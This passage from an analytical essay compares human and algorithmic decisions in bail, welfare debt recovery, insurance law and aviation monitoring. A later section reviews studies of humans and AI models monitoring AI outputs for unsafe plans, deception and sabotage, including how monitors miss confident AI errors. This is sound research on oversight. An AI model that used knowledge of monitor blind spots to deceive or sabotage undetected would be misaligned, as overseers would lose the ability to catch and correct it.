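Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how well judges choose when to override an algorithm's recommendations in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

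A judge may override the algorithm because she wants fewer people in jail, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues calculated each judge's *misconduct rate*, the share of people she released who missed court or were arrested again. They compared it with the rate the algorithm would have had by releasing the same share of defendants.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Court shifts largely determine which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For each judge, the researchers plotted defendants' misconduct rate against the release rate, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had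 released everyone. They then repeated this for the defendants below each risk score.

| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misconduct compared with the algorithm at the same release rate | 2.4 points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 points |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 14.1 points |

The first two results are fairly secure. A more cautious version of the method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still puts at least 87% of judges below the algorithm. Without the comparison between judges, the data would only narrow that share to between 0% and 98%.

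The third result, that most judges would do better by tossing a coin, is much weaker. Given the standard error of the estimated share of such judges, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The comparison also depends on the estimate of 14.7%, which has a standard error of 1 point. The observed misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, only slightly more than one standard error above that estimate.

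The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and not only by luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise. Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts that the algorithm used, but they used other information differently. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race.

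Estimates for individual judges are too noisy, even with hundreds of cases each, to reliably identify the better judges and let only them override. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, while experience, party and a law degree made no clear difference.

Judges can also have reasons unrelated to the defendant for following or rejecting a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline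 cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

### The Dane County trial

Angelova and colleagues had to infer what the algorithm would have achieved from differences between judges, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial. They calculated the PSA for every case over 30 months from 2017 to 2019 and showed it to the judge in a randomly chosen half. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests. "Release" in the table means release without cash bail.

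| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge releases, PSA recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge sets bail, PSA recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it more often, in about 75% of cases compared with 70%. But they set cash bail about as often, in 25.6% of cases compared with 25.2%. The score seems to have affected who had to pay bail more than how many people did. It did not significantly change the judges' error rate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that judges who saw the score were more lenient towards women, while their decisions about men hardly changed.

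An *error* here means either releasing someone who then misses court or has a new arrest, or setting bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can count the needless bails directly, but a randomised trial can still show whether they became more or less common. Within each half of the trial,

$$\text{needless bail} = P(\text{would behave}) - P(\text{released and behaved}).$$

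The first term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves apart from chance, so it cancels out when we compare them. Suppose judges release 750 of 1,000 people in each half, and 600 of those released behave well in the first half and 610 in the second. The second half then has ten fewer bad releases and ten fewer needless bails, regardless of how many people given bail would have behaved well without it.

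The PSA is harder to evaluate on its own because no court used it that way. Without seeing the score, judges released 195 people for whom it recommended bail, and set bail for 89 for whom it recommended release. The court knows how the 195 behaved, but not how the 89 would have behaved. If 10% of the 195 had a new arrest for violence, twice the rate in the whole trial, the judges would have been right about roughly 175 of them and the PSA about 20. Even if the PSA had also been right about all 89 of the others, its total would have been about 109, still below the judges' 175.

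Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have set needless bail significantly more often than the judges did, and would have made significantly more errors overall when the outcome was violent crime. The comparison is closer for new arrests of any kind. If 30% of the 195 had a new arrest, the judges' lead would be 78 cases, and the 89 unknown cases could reverse it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, but that test dates from 2024 or earlier.

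These results depend on treating needless bail and a new crime as equally bad. If 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime, a court that released everyone would be wrong about only 5% of defendants, while a judge who set bail for 25% would be wrong about at least 20% of all defendants. Anyone who considers a violent crime much worse than needless bail could rank the judge and the PSA differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows the two errors to be weighted differently.

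The researchers describe the trial's data as interim and present the results as an illustration of their method. The same judges decided cases with and without the score, so what they learned from the score in one case could have affected their decision in the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges on the Dane County cases to study how judges' responses could bias the estimated effect.

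The PSA was harsher than the judges in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah, where Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 first arrests in a similar trial. When Utah judges did not have the score, they released only 18% of people without cash bail, although the PSA recommended this for about 66%. When they had the score, they released 24% without cash bail. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

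### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most judges did worse than the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city, while the Dane County judges did better than the PSA. The studies differ in place and tool, but also in how they measure performance. Angelova and colleagues hold the number of releases fixed and ask whether the judge released the right people. Ben-Michael and colleagues also count it as an error if the court sets bail for too many people.

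The published mid-Atlantic averages imply that about 29% of the people whom judges released against the algorithm's advice missed court or were arrested again. If each release counts as either right or wrong, the judges were right in about 71% of these overrides. Angelova and colleagues still count such releases against the judges if the judges could have released safer people instead.

Judges' overrides are harder to justify when they detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. About 14% of the people they released in line with the algorithm's advice missed court or were arrested again. The estimate for everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, including those the judges detained, is 13.8%. The detained people therefore do not seem to have been riskier than those released, though the margin of error for such a small group is wide. If a judge considers both errors equally bad,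 detention is justified only when the risk of misconduct is above 50%. Such a judge needs much less evidence to release someone the algorithm recommended detaining, because most of those people would not miss court or be arrested again.

### Risk is not the legal question

A judge deciding whether to set bail needs to know whether bail would make a difference, so even a perfect forecast of what the defendant would do if released is not enough. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types by what would happen under each decision.

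| | No new arrest with cash bail | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest if released** | Safe | Backlash |
| **New arrest if released** | Preventable | Rearrested either way |

Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups would have a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut this to 5 in the first group but leave it at 20 in the second, perhaps because most people there can pay. The risk score is the same for both groups, but bail reduces new arrests only in the first. Nobody can observe whether bail would prevent a particular defendant's new arrest, because the court can either set bail or release the defendant without it, not both.

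The legal question also varies with the stage of the case. Under the law in the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges are supposed to release most people and minimise misconduct, which is at least close to what the algorithm predicts. A sentencing judge may also consider punishment and rehabilitation, so a forecast of reoffending cannot show that she was wrong to give a low-risk offender a long sentence for a terrible crime.

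For release decisions, the case-level benchmark that Ferrario recommends would require knowing how every defendant would behave without bail, including those in jail. Bounds and comparisons between groups can make up for some of the missing information, but nobody can determine whether the judge or the algorithm was right about a particular jailed defendant.

### Robodebt and two kinds of averaging

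Computer errors in benefits are often easier to prove, because the law fixes the amount each person should receive. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known example. It used fixed arithmetic instead of a trained model. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) describes how the government compared the income benefit recipients had declared with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If a recipient could not explain a difference, the system often spread the annual figure evenly over the year and used that average to calculate a debt.

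Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. A woman claims it for 13 fortnights while she is out of work. She then works for the other 13 fortnights of the year, earning $1,300 a fortnight and claiming nothing. Her earnings over the year average $650 a fortnight.

| While she was claiming | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
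| Income per fortnight | $0 | $650 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $250 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $3,250 |

She owes nothing, but the averaged figures produce a debt of $3,250. She has to find old payslips to disprove it. Before the scheme, officials did more of this checking themselves.

Robodebt averaged income within each person's case, replacing what a person earned each fortnight with a figure that was not true of any fortnight. Judging a system by its average accuracy means averaging across people after the system has decided each case. An agency could use actual payslips and judge the system by its average error, or it could average each person's income over time and then check each debt individually. Robodebt is therefore not evidence against average-level evaluation as such.

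An average-level test could still have missed the problem if it compared only the total benefits due with the total under averaging. Suppose a second person claims the same benefit all year and earns $300 every other fortnight. His benefit should fall by $75 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $975 in total, but his average income is $150 a fortnight, so the averaged figures show no reduction. In the totals, errors of this kind would partly cancel errors of the first kind. An audit that measured the size of each person's error would have found both.

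The law required income figures for each fortnight, so an averaged figure could not establish a debt on its own, even if it was correct. The government conceded this in a Federal Court case in 2019. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it noted that the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people on this invalid basis.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

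Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation, before relying on it. A wrong flag meant an unnecessary inquiry, not an immediate debt. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though the city had left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality. After developers reweighted the training data, the difference largely disappeared in their tests.

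Amsterdam then ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model was again biased, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project.

An average-level comparison was enough for that decision. If a model finds no more problems than the caseworkers, the city has little reason to pay for it or accept its risks, whoever was right about each applicant. The comparison between groups still mattered, and only the live pilot showed that the correction had not lasted. Problems that both the model and the caseworkers missed are in neither record, like cancers that nobody flags for a biopsy.

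### What the law requires in each case

Courts and regulators have mostly responded to decision-support systems by regulating how officials and companies reach a decision about a person. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had mentioned his high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with a secret formula. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individual sentence based on accurate information. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also include a warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

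Under the ruling, Loomis had a right to a judge who considered his own case, but the tool did not have to meet a minimum accuracy or have a proven error rate. One of the required warnings was that nobody had yet completed a study validating COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR allows such decisions only on limited grounds. If the ground is a contract or the person's consent, they can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

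The same court dealt with explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she is entitled to a clear account of how the system used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but giving her a complex formula is not. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against her rights. An explanation could reveal that the credit agency had the wrong address for her, but a company can satisfy the ruling by honestly explaining a formula that predicts badly.

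Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Since 2024, a federal rule has required them to consider a patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. Guidance from February 2024 allows plans to use software to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but they cannot stop paying based on that prediction alone.

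California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to health insurers. An AI tool must use information about the patient's own clinical circumstances and cannot rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also review their tools periodically to improve accuracy and reliability, but the law sets no maximum error rate.

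Every prediction, including a doctor's, relies on what happened to other people. In practice, these coverage rules determine which facts about the patient an insurer must consider. Suppose software predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 14 days in a nursing facility, and her notes show a serious infection on day 10. The infection is a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, and a reviewer who reads the notes might catch it. But if reviewers also extend or shorten many other stays for poor reasons, as the bail judges did with their overrides, decisions could become less accurate on average even though every patient receives the individual consideration the law requires.

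The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty of accuracy, because it will require an appropriate level of accuracy, as well as human oversight, from high-risk systems, including some that courts, benefits agencies and lenders use. Legislators have delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The accuracy duty will concern a system's overall performance, so a system that meets it can still be wrong about a particular applicant.

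A right of appeal can correct individual errors, but only for people who use it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed about 10% of the requests for care that Medicare Advantage plans refused in advance in 2022. The plans reversed 83% of those refusals in full or in part. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 8% of all refusals were wrong. The true share could be far higher because nobody reviewed the other 90%, though errors may have been less common among those refusals if people with strong cases were more likely to appeal.

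## Safety-critical monitoring

A monitor is a person or system that watches a process and repeatedly decides whether to raise an alarm. A missed alarm may leave no time to correct the mistake, whereas people can appeal against a refused insurance claim. Because danger is usually rare, average accuracy is a very poor measure of a monitor's performance.

Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous. The table compares three monitors on 100,000 cases.

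| | Never alarms | Catches 90%, false alarms on 1% | Always alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Dangers missed | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 999 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.1% |

The monitor that never alarms is the most accurate of the three. The monitor that alarms only on some cases is better only if a missed danger is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm (999 ÷ 90), as it clearly is when a miss means a plane crash. The case-level benchmark is no more useful than accuracy here. Either the silent monitor or the one that always alarms is right on every case, so an oracle choosing between them would be perfect, even though neither monitor uses any information about the case.

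Evaluators need to report misses and false alarms separately. False alarm rates are easy to measure because safe cases are plentiful, but miss rates are much harder because dangerous cases are rare. If a monitor catches all of 300 dangerous cases, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. But if only one case in 1,000 is dangerous, they need about 300,000 cases to find those 300. They can instead build a test from known dangers, but the result then applies only to dangers of that kind.

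Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Operators who tire of false alarms may raise the alarm threshold, and the monitor will then miss more real problems.

### Average and specific risk in aircraft landing

Aviation engineers have dealt with rare dangers for decades, and satellite-guided landing is a well-documented example. A ground station or satellite sends the aircraft corrections to its GPS position and the information it needs to calculate a *protection level*. This is a bound that the aircraft's position error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is larger than the error the approach can tolerate, the approach is unavailable. The danger is a position that is badly wrong without warning, which engineers call a loss of *integrity*.

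Pullen, Walter and Enge, in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, an article in the trade magazine GPS World with data up to 2010, distinguish two ways to calculate this danger. *Average risk* treats everything unknown as random and averages over it, while *specific risk* assumes that each credible fault occurs in its worst form. This definition is their own, because they know of no single one agreed on in aviation.

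Let $p_k$ be the chance of fault $k$ on one approach, $s$ the form it takes, and $m_k(s)$ the chance that the system then gives a dangerously wrong position without a warning. In these terms,

$$R_{\text{average}} = \sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}_s[m_k(s)], \qquad R_{\text{specific},k} = \max_s m_k(s).$$

Suppose a fault occurs on one approach in 100,000. The monitor always detects it, except in one form that accounts for 1% of occurrences and that the monitor misses one time in ten. The average risk of an undetected fault is one in 100 million per approach. The specific risk on an approach where that form occurs is one in ten, because the form's rarity does not protect passengers already exposed to it.

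Specific risk is still less strict than the per-case requirement, because receiver noise remains random and the result is a probability even in the worst conditions. Specific risk is closest to a coverage guarantee for groups named in advance, with each foreseeable condition treated as a group.

For the landing system that Pullen and colleagues describe, the limit was 2 in 10 million per approach. Engineers divide such a limit using a *fault tree*, a diagram that branches from the loss of integrity into its possible causes, such as a failed ground receiver or a disturbance in the upper atmosphere. They give each cause a share of the limit. The chance that at least one cause occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the causes are linked, so a system that stays within every share also stays within the limit.

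Links between failures matter for a branch that requires two failures at once. If two receivers each fail on one approach in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one in 100 million. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both, both fail on about one in a million, which is 100 times as often. Pullen and colleagues warn that similar satellites and receivers often share weaknesses, so engineers who assume independence can miss risks larger than the worst cases they spend their time on.

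The limit allows one loss of integrity in 5 million approaches, or one in about 24 years of continuous approaches lasting 150 seconds each. To show with 95% confidence that the system met this limit, an airline would need around 15 million approaches without a loss. Engineers therefore have to rely on models of how each fault behaves rather than on observed landings.

### What the stricter standard costs

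Pullen and colleagues compared the protection levels of the American satellite-based system with its actual errors at fixed stations between 2004 and 2010. They estimated that the records held between 28 million and 140 million independent measurements. The error should exceed the protection level once in 10 million measurements, so an exact bound would have failed about 3 to 14 times. When each quarter's largest error occurred, the protection level was on average more than five times that error.

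This shows that the bounds were very cautious by the standard of average risk, but they may still have been right by the standard of specific risk, because the worst forms of a fault may not have occurred in those seven years.

The caution makes the service less available. Pullen and colleagues estimate that users who accept average risk could divide the horizontal bound by 2.5. In their example, the satellites are then placed well enough for the system to be usable over 99.9% of the time, up from about 98.5%. This cuts the time without service from about 131 hours a year to less than 9.

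They give several reasons why ships, trains and cars should not inherit the aviation standard. Specific risk combines the chance of harm with aviation's aversion to it, which few other users share. With an average risk, a harbour master can see the probability and decide how cautious to be. The aviation standard also penalises any system that omits a sensor which might have revealed the fault, even if the sensor would cost more than it is worth. It also directs effort to a few extreme scenarios. One of these, a 40-metre error from an atmospheric disturbance, almost certainly has a probability below one in 10 billion per approach, but it took up a significant part of the work on reducing risk.

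The last reason applies to aviation too, because engineers who spend time on one strange scenario have less for shared hardware failures. Pullen and colleagues nevertheless credit specific risk with part of the improvement in air safety. A ship that loses the signal can often slow down or stop, which an aircraft cannot do, so the two can reasonably use different standards.

### Current aviation rules

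The limit of 2 in 10 million is historical, and designers should take today's figure from the current standards in Annex 10 to the international convention on civil aviation. *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026), from Fiji's civil aviation authority (CAAF), records that the annex changed again in May 2026. The text still lists integrity and availability as separate requirements, alongside accuracy and continuity.

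ICAO, the United Nations agency responsible for the annex, defines the signal requirements for an aircraft receiver with no faults, and adds requirements for ground-based systems that support landings in the lowest visibility. The aircraft's own equipment needs separate rules.

American rules for large aircraft now address the gap between average and specific risk. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, has been in force since 26 September 2024. It requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The FAA says its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause an accident.

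Suppose a backup system is out of order on one flight in 10,000 without anyone knowing, and the main system fails once in 100,000 flight hours. On average, both are out of order once in a billion flight hours. But on a flight where the backup has already failed, the risk is one in 100,000 per hour, 10,000 times the average. The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1*, on the FAA guidance of that name, gives one in a billion per flight hour as the average limit for catastrophic failures. This aircraft would pass if that limit were the only standard. Under the same guidance, designers are to assume that systems will fail on any given flight, so aviation uses both average-level and case-level standards.

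### People and AI checking AI outputs

AI developers also need monitors to catch harmful outputs from their models. They have no equivalent of a fault tree, because nobody can list all the ways an output might be harmful or calculate the worst case. They have to test how well people and AI models detect problems.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, from October 2026, is the largest such test so far, with 416 raters giving 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The AI alone, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 65.3% of the items, and the most common answer among three unassisted raters was right on 62.5%. An oracle would have been right on 78.0%.

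Only about 31% of the items are about whether an AI system's behaviour is unsafe, deceptive or suspicious. The largest dataset tests cultural knowledge, and the second largest is about which of two replies a user preferred. The researchers also kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected one on hidden flaws in code because the model was right 95.8% of the time. The oracle's 12.7-point advantage therefore comes from tasks on which both people and AI make many errors, and it may be much smaller on an ordinary stream of outputs.

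The researchers tried to capture the advantage with *routers*, which decide whose answer to use on each item. One kind takes the more confident answer. Another uses the humans' answer whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. A third uses both confidence scores to predict how likely each answer is to be right. The researchers took the AI's confidence from its own stated estimate or from how well its answers agreed across five attempts at the same question. They also tried estimating confidence from a smaller model's internal state, and asking another language model to choose whose answer to use after seeing only the question.

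The researchers tested the main routers in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. The best router for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the humans and the AI. Even that average is biased upward, because the researchers picked the best router after seeing the test results. Some combinations did gain accuracy. With Sonnet and unassisted raters, for example, taking the more confident answer raised accuracy over all 3,163 test items from 67.0% to 67.9%. This gain passes the average-level test but is less than a tenth of the oracle's.

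The routers did worst on the three datasets where monitoring matters most, which cover unsafe plans, deception and sabotage. In these, about 59% of the errors that humans could have corrected got past all three routers that the researchers compared, compared with 3% to 4% in the other five datasets. The AI was often confidently wrong. On unsafe household tasks for a robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases where the humans were right. A router that sends only uncertain cases to people will miss all of these, as it would have missed the psychiatric emergencies that chatbots confidently underrated.

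### Flagging what either one flags

The either-flags rule can be applied without determining who is right. The published disagreements show what it would have done in two groups of tasks. In the first, the question was whether a robot should refuse a household task with clearly specified objects and actions. In the second, it was whether a trading agent's report about insider tips was deceptive.

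| Adding a second monitor | Extra dangers caught | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks: humans added to Sonnet | 48 | 15 |
| Robot tasks: Sonnet added to humans | 2 | 1 |
| Trading reports: humans added to Sonnet | 0 | 2 |
| Trading reports: Sonnet added to humans | 4 | 31 |

Adding people to Sonnet is very worthwhile for the robot tasks but pointless for the trading reports. A developer could learn this by running a small test on each kind of task, without a router.

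The results in the first row would look much worse in ordinary use. If the test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe tasks but only one in 1,000 were unsafe in practice, the same rates would give about 312 false alarms for each extra danger caught. The human answers for the robot tasks came from only 11 unassisted raters, so other people might do noticeably better or worse.

### Help that removes corrections

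The October researchers also tested two ways of helping raters. In one, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about.

| | Sonnet's three answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
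| Accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Correction opportunity | 12.7% → about 7.1% | 13.2% → about 8.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of items on which people could correct the AI fell by about 40%. Raters who worked alone missed 10.3% of the unsafe detailed plans, while those with help missed 18.8% or 15.1%. Raters with help made fewer errors on safe plans, so an average over both kinds of plan would partly hide the increase in missed unsafe plans.

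For example, in one item an assistant answered a question in a way that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called the denial deceptive, which matched the reference answer. Sonnet's suggestions included that reading, but two of the three raters who saw them chose the other reading.

These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed. The raters were members of the public recruited online, and people trained to detect sabotage might be harder to mislead. The models that gave the help could not search the web, but the versions the researchers scored could do so on two datasets, so the suggestions may have been worse than the model's own answers.

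*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, from May 2026, found that routing scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, whereas the October result was a small loss. This difference has limited importance because the May figure is the best result over one pooled test set, while the October figure is an average over 260 combinations. The May researchers also calculate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, barely above the 5% false-positive rate that researchers usually accept.

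The May routers also left 93% to 99% of items to the AI, which was much more accurate than the raters. They could hardly identify which items to send to the raters instead, because on the deception tasks the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

The two studies differ somewhat on how AI assistance affects raters' accuracy. In the May study, seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. In the October study, assistance lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong. Raters in the May study received assistance only on items where the AI was unsure, so they saw fewer confident mistakes. In both studies, assistance helped mainly when the AI was already right, so it adds little to a monitoring system that already includes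 the AI.

### Which errors can be bounded

Under the either-flags rule, the system misses a harmful action only if both monitors miss it. This guarantee holds in every case, but the rule adds false alarms and requires both monitors to check everything. If an AI agent takes 100,000 actions a day and a person needs half a minute to check each one, human checking takes 833 hours a day. If people check only the actions that the AI monitor is unsure about, the guarantee no longer covers the AI's confident mistakes. Full double-checking therefore makes sense for a small set of serious actions, such as deleting a database, but not for everything an agent does.

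Requiring alarms from both monitors would give the opposite guarantee, about false alarms, but this rule is rarely acceptable when the danger is serious.

For known faults, engineers can bound the risk under each foreseeable condition by accepting that the service will sometimes be unavailable, as they do in aviation. AI developers can't calculate the worst form of a deceptive message, but they can copy the practice of withdrawing a service when the monitor might fail. If an agent has no permission to make payments above $100, the user can't lose more than that on a single payment by the agent, whatever the monitor misses. The drawback is that the user has to approve larger payments.

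No rule for combining monitors can limit how many dangers all of them miss. Developers can only estimate how common these dangers are, by testing the monitors on known ones. They should repeat the test regularly because a monitor can stop working without anyone noticing. If a monitor breaks at a random time in a way the test can detect, the fault lasts six months on average before a yearly test finds it, or three and a half days before a weekly test does. The FAA's new rule addresses a similar problem by including in an aircraft's mandatory limitations any inspections the manufacturer identifies as necessary.

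## How to choose the standard for a workflow

Breast screening and the diagnosis of one patient call for different standards, although both are medicine. A list of fields, such as Ferrario's, is therefore not enough to choose the standard. The choice is also a moral one, because some people care most about how many people a system fails, and others about whether it failed anyone it could have served correctly.

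### The argument from fewer errors

The moral argument for the average-level benchmark has three premises.

1. Errors with equally serious consequences are equally bad, whoever suffers them.
2. A procedure that makes fewer such errors leaves fewer people wronged.
3. An institution should choose the procedure that leaves the fewest people wronged.

A hospital should therefore judge a team by its total errors, and prefer it to any component that makes more errors on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher John Taurek that shows the appeal of this standard. A rising tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Intuitively, she should save the five.

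The premises cover only equally serious errors. To compare a missed tumour with a needless follow-up visit, the hospital has to give each a weight and add them up, and then enough small harms can outweigh a grave one. As *Quantifying Harm* (2022) explains, if harms add up, some number of moderate headaches is worse than a premature death. In an example from Derek Parfit, a doctor can treat either Blue, who faces 100 days of pain, or several other patients, who face 10 days each. If there are more than ten others, treating them removes more pain in total, but Parfit thought most of us would treat Blue.

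Parfit still thought that small benefits to many people could outweigh a large benefit to one. In one case, everyone faces 100 days of pain, and a doctor can spare either one patient, Blue, all 100 days or everyone 10 days each. With enough people, he thought it clearly false that the doctor should spend the whole treatment on Blue. In his view, Blue's claim was stronger when the others faced only 10 days of pain, because she was then much worse off than they were. This is a reason for a hospital to give severe errors extra weight or set a separate limit on them, while still counting the effects on everyone.

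### The argument from one person's claim

The moral argument for judging single cases draws on contractualism, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. According to *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), objections to a principle must rest on what it does to particular people, not on overall welfare.

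1. Each person can object to a procedure because of what it does to her.
2. A patient has a serious objection if a correct judgement of her case was at hand and the procedure discarded it.
3. Other patients' gains do not happen to her, so they do not answer her objection.
4. A procedure is acceptable only if the hospital can answer every serious objection to it.

A hospital that discards right answers therefore cannot excuse itself by pointing to a good average.

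But other patients can object just as strongly to the alternative. In the example with 10,000 scans, team B lost 300 of the clinician's right answers but corrected 700 of her wrong ones. If the hospital drops the AI to protect the 300 patients, the other 700 can also say that a correct judgement was available. Some contractualists answer the swimmers' case by cancelling one person's claim on each rock against the other, which leaves four claims on the larger rock. By the same reasoning, the 300 claims against the team cancel 300 in its favour, leaving 400 in its favour. If this step is sound, which some philosophers dispute, both arguments favour fewer errors whenever the errors are equally serious.

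It is also unclear what "at hand" means when nobody knew which answer was right. Many contractualists ask what people could object to in advance (*ex ante*). If the team lowers every patient's risk of a wrong reading from 10% to 6%, every patient has a reason to accept it, including those it later harms. But risks are often unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer under a flight path who gains nothing from air travel but could die from falling debris. Patients in a group for which the AI raises the error rate are in a similar position and can object in advance.

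Considering only each person's risk in advance can also go wrong. In a case from Sophia Reibetanz, 100 people work in a field that contains one hidden mine. Another person could disarm it but would certainly get pneumonia. If she refuses, one worker will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has only a 1% chance of being injured, so no single worker's risk outweighs her pneumonia, yet it seems wrong to leave the mine. Likewise, a rare but severe error can look negligible when a hospital spreads the risk over thousands of patients.

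*On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should judge risky decisions by their outcomes. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes weighing both the harms that occur and the risks people face. A hospital can follow this proposal by limiting both the number of severe harms and the risk in each group.

Frances Kamm's ambulance cases help identify when one person's claim is strongest. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. But they would not let a driver refuse to brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if braking means her five passengers will die. Similarly, a hospital may adopt an AI system that will predictably mislead some clinicians, but a clinician who can see that the AI has mistaken a pacemaker wire for a tumour should not follow it just because it is usually right.

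### Seven steps

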